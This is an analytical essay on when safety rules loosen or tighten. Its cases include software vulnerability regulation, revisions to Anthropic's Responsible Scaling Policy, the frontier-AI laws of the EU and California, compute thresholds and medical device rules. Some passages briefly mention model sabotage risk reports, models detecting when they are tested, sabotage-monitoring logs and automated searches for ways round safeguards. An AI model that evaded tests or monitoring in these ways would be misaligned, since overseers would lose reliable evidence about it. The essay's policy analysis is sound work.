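Breaches were common for decades before any of these rules existed. One suggested explanation is that no single visible disaster ever triggered a lasting series of tighter requirements, as a plane crash or a poisonous medicine might have.

The history does not fit this well, because a visible disaster was apparently neither enough to bring about strict rules nor necessary for them. In 2017 the WannaCry attack forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, and weeks later NotPetya shut down much of the shipping company Maersk. Both were front-page news, but neither led to premarket review of ordinary software. The SolarWinds attack led to a new rule, but it applied only to federal suppliers, relied on their own statements that they complied, and lasted less than four years. The Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these rules,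 and the Commission justified it by the poor state of many products, not by a single disaster.

A narrower version of the suggestion is harder to dismiss. Perhaps what was missing was a disaster with many identifiable deaths. Regulators did review software whose failure could obviously kill people, but only as part of an aircraft or a medical device. In most breaches, many people instead lose some money or privacy, and the public can blame the criminals as well as the company that failed to secure its systems.

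Premarket review also suits this kind of product badly. If an ordinary program had needed a 12-to-18-month level 4 evaluation, its maker would have had to either leave known flaws in place or sell a version nobody had checked. That is a good reason to rely on postmarket controls, but it does not explain why most makers went so long without a legal duty even to provide updates.

### More flaws found than fixed

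*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws in the public catalogue by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The firm says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Cornelißen cites a slightly lower rival count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 the year before.

Fixes have not kept pace with discoveries, at least where outsiders can check. In Project Glasswing, the AI developer Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful model to look for security flaws, and it reports some of the results to open-source projects. By 2 November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's public ledger contained 5,276 after VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn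 entries. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the projects and marked a further 217, or about 4%, as fixed. The number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 in the previous eight weeks, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The ledger probably makes the situation look worse than it is. VulnCheck itself traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also notes that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Some findings need no repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 reports and concluded that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

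Still, somebody has to read every report to find that out. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and it called its human capacity the bottleneck (*An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The people who receive the reports, many of them volunteers, face the same shortage.

These figures reflect how hard people are looking for flaws more than how many flaws exist, so they would be poor evidence for loosening or tightening a rule. The rise does not show that software became more dangerous in 2026. Many of the flaws had been there for years, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the rise to organisations clearing backlogs and examining neglected projects. A fall would be just as hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*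 observes that a dip often means analysts are ill or on holiday.

A more informative measure is the share of flaws that attackers use, which VulnCheck puts at a steady 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. Most of the new discoveries have therefore not led to known attacks, but because the total has doubled, attackers are using roughly twice as many flaws as before.

### Faster repairs, and whether defenders can keep up

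Regulators have responded mainly by demanding faster repairs. On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly while letting them defer low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). The deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. In the worst cases, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in.

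CISA linked the order to AI, which was increasing the number of known flaws and leaving less time to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The order also affects private companies, because FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). The government no longer requires suppliers to describe how they develop software, but it is now requiring some of them to show how quickly they repair it.

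Defenders' growing skill could offset some of this pressure. They can search their code before release, which attackers usually cannot, and every flaw they remove is permanently gone from that version. APNIC cites Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as an example of how a team with AI tools can find and fix hundreds of problems in one release. In July, a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

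If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they should often find the same flaws, so whoever acts first has a large advantage. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, which may reflect this overlap, although some of the increase could be due to bookkeeping. Overlap helps defenders who repair flaws promptly, but it makes flaws left unrepaired for months more dangerous because someone else is likely to find them.

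The balance will therefore probably differ between products. A browser maker with a large staff and automatic updates can use better searches to improve security within days. The owner of an old router that is no longer supported gains nothing, and attackers can still use the new tools against it. This is a good argument for the European rules on updates, and for spending at least as much on repairs as on searches.

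Even a successful defence would not justify the kind of loosening the FDA allowed for spinal screws. Studying a screw does not make it more likely to break, but a maker that searches its code with this year's tools is protected only against attackers who have no better ones. A rule based on such searches would therefore have to require new searches as the tools improved, even for a program that nobody had changed or broken into.

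## Frontier AI requirements so far

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text for several paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of the size and released larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. In November it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

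This loosening appears to have rested on thin evidence. Nine months is a short record, and OpenAI would not have heard about most misuse, since people who post fake product reviews don't disclose that GPT-2 wrote them. Holding the model back also no longer offered much protection, because two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

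Developers have since dropped this caution for models of GPT-2's ability, and several now let anyone download far more capable ones. They have also introduced new precautions for their most capable models. Requirements can therefore loosen for a given level of ability while they tighten at the frontier.

### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework links defined levels of AI ability, called capability thresholds, to the tests and safeguards a developer promises to have in place. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

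Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model was about to cross a threshold, the company had to have the next level of safeguards ready before continuing, which implied that it would pause if they weren't ready. But Anthropic wrote the policy, judged the evidence and could amend the rules, so this was much weaker assurance than the FDA's approval of a defibrillator.

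The table shows how each revision scores on the four kinds of change, based on Williams and Freund's analysis and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Moving a capability threshold counts as a change in coverage because it affects which models face stronger requirements.

| Version | Evidence | Who checks | Coverage | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests, more reports | More outside advice | Mixed | Lower in places |
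| 2.1, March 2025 | Less preparation of future tests | Same | Wider | Same |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Same | Same | Lower |
| 3.0, February 2026 | More reports, but one safety argument dropped | Outside review in some cases | Mixed | Lower for future models |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same | Same | Clarified | Same |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Same | More independent | Same | Same |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Timing of extra reports revised | Same | Weapons threshold redefined | Same |
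| 3.4, July 2026 | Redactions must be disclosed | Fewer staff see full reports | Narrower | Same |

The original policy required a full round of tests at least every three months if Anthropic kept improving a model after its main training. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also admitted on its policy updates page that its latest tests had finished three days late, and that some had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.

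A rushed test can miss what a model can do, so the explanation is reasonable. Still, Anthropic loosened the rule because its testers were short of time, without data showing that the models had become safer, so this was pressure-driven loosening.

The interval also mattered because much of the progress in Claude models between June 2024 and February 2025 came from improvements after pretraining, which the interval was supposed to catch. Three successive models in that period had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Yet they rose from 130 to 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

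Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The UN forum similarly moved from pass marks to safety cases for automated vehicles. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, but weakened the one for models that could copy themselves and operate on their own. Crossing the weakened threshold would now lead to more tests but would not automatically require stronger safeguards.

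On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 security standard, which was meant to prevent model theft. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under Level 3.

Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting weapons advice by tricking the model, and that few employees could steal it. This argument about the threat had no new data behind it. It is also incomplete, since a single employee who stole and published the model would give everyone a copy without safeguards. Given the timing, Anthropic was probably fitting the standard to what it could achieve by launch day.

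### Version 3.0 and the implied pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. To avoid relying only on that judgment, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work.

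Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. It also dropped its commitment to explain, once a model passed the lower threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic also removed language implying that it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It moved its strongest security measures, meant to stop theft by the best-resourced states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not commit to them unilaterally. It kept the safeguards it already had.

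In return, Anthropic promised more evidence. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from eight claims that the risk of its models acting against human interests is low. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may detect tests more often than the company thinks. The evaluation group METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

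Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and be free to publish its criticisms. These requirements for the reviewer are good, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its leaders or trustees decide whether the cuts are large enough to require review.

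Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, gave several reasons for the change. The most important was that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky also argued that the old policy had discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could bring huge burdens or even a pause. Finally, the existing security level had taken great effort to reach, and no company could yet reach the highest level.

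Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem but worry that, without the pause its old commitment implied, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would also have been a believable warning, because it would have hurt the company, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without adding the reports, and some people had trusted the old commitment because they thought it was binding.

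They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They add that if only regulation can solve the competition problem, the company should have campaigned harder for it.

Williams and Freund partly defend the change by arguing that the pause was never as firm as it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic relax its limits in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was false. Williams and Freund preferred an openly weaker policy with more reporting.

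That is probably right about honesty, but Anthropic still loosened its requirements mainly because of competition, and it did not claim that anyone had shown the risks to be under control. The reports make up for some of the loss, because a regulator, an employee or a journalist can use them to challenge the company's reasoning. They could not do that with a threshold the company quietly declined to declare.

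### The threshold for automated research

Later revisions mostly concerned what counts as automating AI research. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold referred to doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since that does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress. Alternatively, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

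Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to reach. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady or falling. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. That is a fair reading of its purpose, but a company in this position could rely on AI for almost all of its research without triggering the rule.

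Between these revisions, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to cover a model that lets a well-funded team work without one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. On 9 November it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can hold because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.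 On 5 November AP (2026) had reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic thus tightened its requirements because of a forecast, before any current model had met the threshold. At this level it plans to log all critical AI development work, search the logs for signs of sabotage, and have at least one outside expert review its Risk Reports. It had already finished one of the planned measures, an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system met its target in October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself set the target and judged whether the system had met it.

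### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Google also let competitors' behaviour affect what they require of themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In that version, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger and left it to other company rules.

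If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is vaguer. It describes some safeguards as worthwhile for society only if the whole industry adopts them, and says Google's adoption may depend on what others do.

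Some clauses in Anthropic's current policy tighten its requirements. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model above the automated-research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. It will also try to copy any single rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but won't necessarily delay development until it has done so.

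Anthropic expects that it often won't be able to tell whether these clauses apply, because it would need to know what rivals are developing in secret. The FDA avoids this problem with defibrillators because it can hold every maker to the same rule, so no maker has to guess whether a competitor is skipping the tests. All three frameworks are attempts to make up for the lack of such an authority, and under OpenAI's and Google's clauses, one careless developer can cause requirements to weaken at other companies.

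### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Only the organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding software flaws, could use it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

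The written policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic had been assessing hacking ability but had never made it a formal threshold, and version 3.0 had removed the references to it two months earlier. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have thought hacking unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The current policy still has no threshold for hacking. The policy alone therefore understated Anthropic's caution in April, when the company set the strictest limit on a release that year.

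On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The two models had the same pretraining loss, 0.250, so lower capability does not explain why the restriction ended. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, says that new safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic loosened one requirement by widening access and tightened another by adding safeguards. The FDA did something similar when it reclassified spinal screws, but it had evidence from decades of surgery, while Anthropic had two months of evidence. Anthropic's safeguards also face deliberate attackers, so a first few weeks without incident would be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

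### Laws in Europe and California, and the White House Accord

Governments have set their own requirements, based partly on how much computing goes into a model. Computing is measured in operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

| | Which models or companies | Main evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations, or others the Commission designates | Tests, risk assessment, serious-incident reports | European Commission |
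| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Published framework, release reports, incident reports | State officials, after the fact |
| White House Accord | Companies that sign | Internal controls and outside audits | Auditors the companies hire |

The EU AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine their makers from August 2026. Makers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which explains how to assess and reduce the most serious risks. The code calls for independent outside testing except in some cases, such as when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

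California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a company's strongest model may be unreleased. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its ability index, against 179.4 for its best public model, according to 机器之心.

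Companies can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives lawyers a reason to advise promising less. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy do not all carry the same legal weight.

Neither law requires a government to approve a model before release. In that respect, they are closer to how the Cyber Resilience Act treats ordinary software than to how the FDA treats defibrillators. They still clearly tighten requirements, since no government required this evidence from frontier developers before 2025.

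The Accord has less legal force but goes further on independent checking. According to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are therefore due to choose auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors can begin work without the standards, but it will be hard to compare one company's audit with another's.

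### How a fixed compute threshold loosens

A threshold of 10^26 operations can cover less and less without anyone amending it. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers need less computing to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a model that once took *C* operations will take

*C*/*g*^*t*

after *t* years. With the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The law would then no longer cover a new model with exactly the ability that it covered at the start. The MOT's 40-year exemption works in a similar way, but the cars it releases are old and little used, while the models that drop below a compute threshold can be among the most capable on sale.

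The threshold can also tighten without any change to the law, because more models will exceed it each year if developers use the gains for ever larger training runs. Lawmakers had some reason to expect this, since the computing power used to train leading models had been growing quickly for years.

In December 2026, evidence emerged that the loosening had already begun. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. The article also suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

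backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers later training as well as pretraining, and that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. If even one did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but its duty to publish a safety report at release would cover only the models above the threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

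Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At a threefold gain per year, a tenfold cut restores the original coverage for about two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year, and at that rate the cut would do so for only about 15 months. A lower threshold therefore needs regular revision. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

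Other measures have problems too. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objected that this ignores what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than its later model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored lower on Anthropic's ability index (137 against 149). A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for a low loss.

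A regulator can fairly easily check the number of operations used to train a model, but that number is becoming a poor guide to what the model can do. A threshold based directly on ability avoids this problem but is much harder to define. Anthropic has split, replaced or reworded its automated-research threshold four times since introducing it in 2024.

### Embedded evaluators and the November pause

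Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They can test internal models that the public has never seen. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators and that the Accord encourages similar steps. Unlike the Boeing engineers who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA, embedded evaluators are not employed by the company they evaluate. This should make it easier for them to object, although the company still controls their access.

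Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay on 30 November 2026. It announced two delays. Some news reports treated them as one, but *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes them separately. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what people intend.

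Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its implied promise to do so. Version 3.1 of its policy had confirmed that the company remained free to pause, but the policy did not require it to in this case. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as the latest, so the pause was not part of the written policy and the company could end it at any time.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Public pressure may have contributed. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several safety researchers had recently broken with the company and that more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Pressure can evidently tighten a requirement as well as loosen it. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after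 the announcement.

The release pause raises the standard for safeguards, but Anthropic will judge for itself when the classifiers are good enough. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company now also waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, which leaves some time to test it first. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. Until Congress does, a company that waits that long risks falling behind competitors that don't.

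## What separates the cases that loosened from those that tightened

A product's age doesn't predict whether its rules will loosen, as the cases of spinal screws and defibrillators show. The table compares 13 decisions on seven other features.

| Decision | Stable product? | Failures seen? | Harm limited and reversible? | Adversary? | Postmarket controls? | Who asked? | Evidence that came first |
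|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loosened** | | | | | | | |
| Spinal screws, lower class | Yes | Usually | One patient, often lasting | No | Yes | Surgeons, makers | Decades of use, published studies |
| Image-reading software, lower class (2020) | No | Seldom | One patient at a time, can be fatal | No | Weak | FDA | Few reports, years of reviews |
| Lane keeping, higher speed | No | Yes, but few cars | Can be fatal | No | Some | Germany | Tests, little customer driving |
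| Truck antilock brakes, suspended (1978) | No | Often | Can be fatal | No | Yes | Truck makers and buyers | Faults in service |
| Light-aircraft equipment, easier targets | Mostly | Usually | Few people, can be fatal | No | Yes | FAA, pilots | Accident records |
| Factory software, less testing | Varies | Usually, before sale | Mostly | No | Yes | Manufacturers | Reasoning about consequences |
| US suppliers' security statements, dropped | No | Often hidden | Can spread widely | Yes | Some | White House | None offered |
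| **Tightened or held** | | | | | | | |
| Defibrillators, full approval | No | Partly | One patient, can be fatal | No | Yes | FDA and its panel | Reports and recalls |
| Image-reading software, exemption refused (2026) | No | Seldom | One patient at a time, can be fatal | No | Weak | A maker, for the exemption | Flaws in makers' tests |
| Truck antilock brakes, required again (1995) | More than before | Yes | Can be fatal | No | Yes | Congress | Two-year fleet trial |
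| Electric-car batteries, no fire in test | No | Yes | Can spread to buildings | No | Yes | Ministry, some makers | Survey of makers' technology |
| Airliner certification, closer oversight | Slow to change | Yes | Hundreds can die | No | Yes | Congress | Two crashes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | Often hidden | Can spread widely | Yes | Added by the Act | European Commission | Poor security of many products |

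### Which features matter

No single factor in the table separates the cases that loosened from those that tightened. Almost every product had some postmarket controls, and most could kill someone. Who asked for a change helps to explain the decision but doesn't predict the result. Makers got what they wanted for spinal screws but not for image-reading software, and regulators initiated some of the loosening and some of the tightening.

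Stability and visible failures are more useful, because together they determine whether a regulator can loosen a rule based on a product's record. Spinal screws had both, and light-aircraft equipment mostly did. Where one was missing, regulators that loosened a rule usually relied on something else. The FDA kept reviewing each new image-reading product, the UN forum relied on track tests, and makers of medical devices could count on later inspections to catch most factory software errors. The White House dropped the security statements without offering a substitute.

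The severity of harm affects how much evidence is needed, which is why field evidence can meet the FAA's target for a light aircraft but not for an airliner.

The presence of an adversary doesn't determine whether requirements loosen or tighten either, since the United States loosened its software security rules while the EU tightened its own. But when there is an adversary, a clean record is a poor reason to loosen requirements.

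The seven features explain why rules loosen better than they explain why rules tighten. Defibrillator makers kept changing parts, which fits the pattern, but the rules for truck brakes and batteries tightened mainly because engineers had learned to build better ones.

These 13 decisions were hand-picked to illustrate different causes, so they cannot prove a general rule. The five yes-or-no features alone allow 32 combinations, and with so few decisions some pattern would probably appear by chance. The table also leaves out products whose rules nobody tried to change. Several entries are judgments that another reader might reasonably make differently, such as whether defibrillator failures are "partly" seen.

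### How much evidence survives a redesign

A simple model shows why stability matters so much. Suppose customers use a product *n* times a year without a failure, and the maker redesigns it once a year. After each redesign, only a fraction *k* of the earlier evidence still applies. The usable evidence is then this year's *n* uses, plus *kn* from last year, *k*²*n* from the year before, and so on:

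*n* + *kn* + *k*²*n* + … = *n*/(1 − *k*)

The total levels off because each redesign eventually wipes out as much old evidence as customers add in a year. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate levels off too, at 3(1 − *k*)/*n*. With 10,000 uses a year, the results are:

| Share of evidence that survives, *k* | Usable evidence in the long run | Upper limit on the failure rate | Years to collect 90% of that evidence |
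|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 uses | 1 in 3,300 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 uses | 1 in 6,700 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 uses | 1 in 33,000 | 22 |

If no evidence carries over from one year to the next, thirty years of safe use prove no more than one year does. If the maker never changes the product, all the evidence still counts, and thirty years give 300,000 uses and an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate.

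A product that changes completely every year (*k* = 0) can have a better record than a stable one if it is used much more. To keep the limit at 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 failure-free uses a year, while a product with *k* = 0.9 needs 30,000.

Poor reporting can cancel the advantage of stability. If the regulator learns of only a fraction *d* of failures, a record with no reported failures gives a limit of 3(1 − *k*)/(*dn*). When 90% of the evidence still applies after each redesign but the regulator learns of only 10% of failures, the limit is 3/*n*, the same as for a product that starts afresh every year and has every failure reported.

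Nobody has measured *k* for the products in the table, and a single number can't show that a change affects some parts of a product more than others. When a defibrillator maker changes its battery supplier, the record of the software that reads heart rhythms may still fully apply, but the old battery's record is a poor guide to the new one. A bad change can also raise the failure rate suddenly, which an average over past versions would miss. The model is useful for comparing products, but a regulator couldn't use it to calculate a safe approval date.

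Regulators can raise *k* somewhat. If makers report their changes and repeat the tests that each change might affect, more of the old record stays relevant. The FDA's order on defibrillators and its advance plans for software updates can both help with this. Attackers lower *k* as their tools improve.

### Approval, withdrawal and lawsuits

How strict approval should be can depend on who tests the product, as well as on the product's record. Henry and colleagues model a planner who tests a product before approving it, and they also consider the case where a firm does the testing. The firm earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad for society, so without regulation it would launch the product immediately and never withdraw it.

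They compare three ways to correct this. Under liability, the firm pays damages for as long as a harmful product stays on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority can order a product off the market but doesn't control its launch. Under authorization, the authority controls both launch and withdrawal, while the firm decides how long to keep testing before it gives up.

Liability and withdrawal affect testing differently even when both would remove a bad product at the same moment. Liability reduces what the firm expects to earn, so the firm is less willing to spend on testing. If testing is cheap, the threat of an ordered withdrawal can instead lead the firm to test longer before launch, because a product with better evidence will probably stay on sale longer.

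The best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If the maker collects the whole benefit, making it pay for all the harm aligns its incentives with society's interests. But a vaccine maker collects only a small part of the vaccine's value, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might abandon a promising vaccine too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that in such cases the regulator should approve more readily, be slower to withdraw and protect the maker from lawsuits. When the benefit to others is small, the regulator should keep its approval and withdrawal standards at the ideal level and use liability to discourage firms from spending too much on testing unpromising products.

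This is a reason to loosen a rule even if nobody has learned anything new about the product's risk. The FAA's easier targets for light-aircraft equipment are a fairly good example, since the agency expected the equipment to prevent more accidents than it caused. Harrison.ai made a similar argument about the shortage of radiologists.

The model assumes that a product is either good or bad and never changes, so old evidence stays valid. It also assumes that information keeps arriving after launch at no direct cost. Both assumptions fit a spinal screw better than a defibrillator whose parts keep changing, or image-reading software whose mistakes are seldom discovered. For products like these, the argument for approving readily and learning later is weaker, because the regulator may learn very little after approval.

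Withdrawal can also be expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren consider when a regulator facing that cost should promise in advance not to reconsider its decision. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also uses a two-stage model: a choice between immediate release and a trial, then a decision to release or withdraw.

### Europe tightens its device law

European medical device law is harder to classify than any case in the table. In 2017 the EU tightened the rules for almost every device at once, including devices with long safe records. It has since loosened them repeatedly, partly because of those records and partly because reviewers and products were becoming scarce.

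Under the old 1993 law, makers of the lowest-risk devices certified their own products. Riskier devices needed a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone, even though a notified body had certified them. The same year, the manufacturer DePuy recalled a type of metal hip joint that failed unusually often. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* (Kyhlstedt, 2022) reports that journalists later used a made-up hip implant to show how a substandard product could get through the system.

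These scandals probably sped up a reform that officials already had reasons to consider. Kyhlstedt notes that criticism of the old law had led the European Commission to set up a working group in 2002, before the scandals.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires more clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies. It also changed how makers assign software to the four risk classes, which rise from Class I through IIa and IIb to III. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, compared the old and new rules for 56 types of medical software. It found that 24 of the 33 types in Class I would move to a higher class, as would two of the 16 types in Class IIa.

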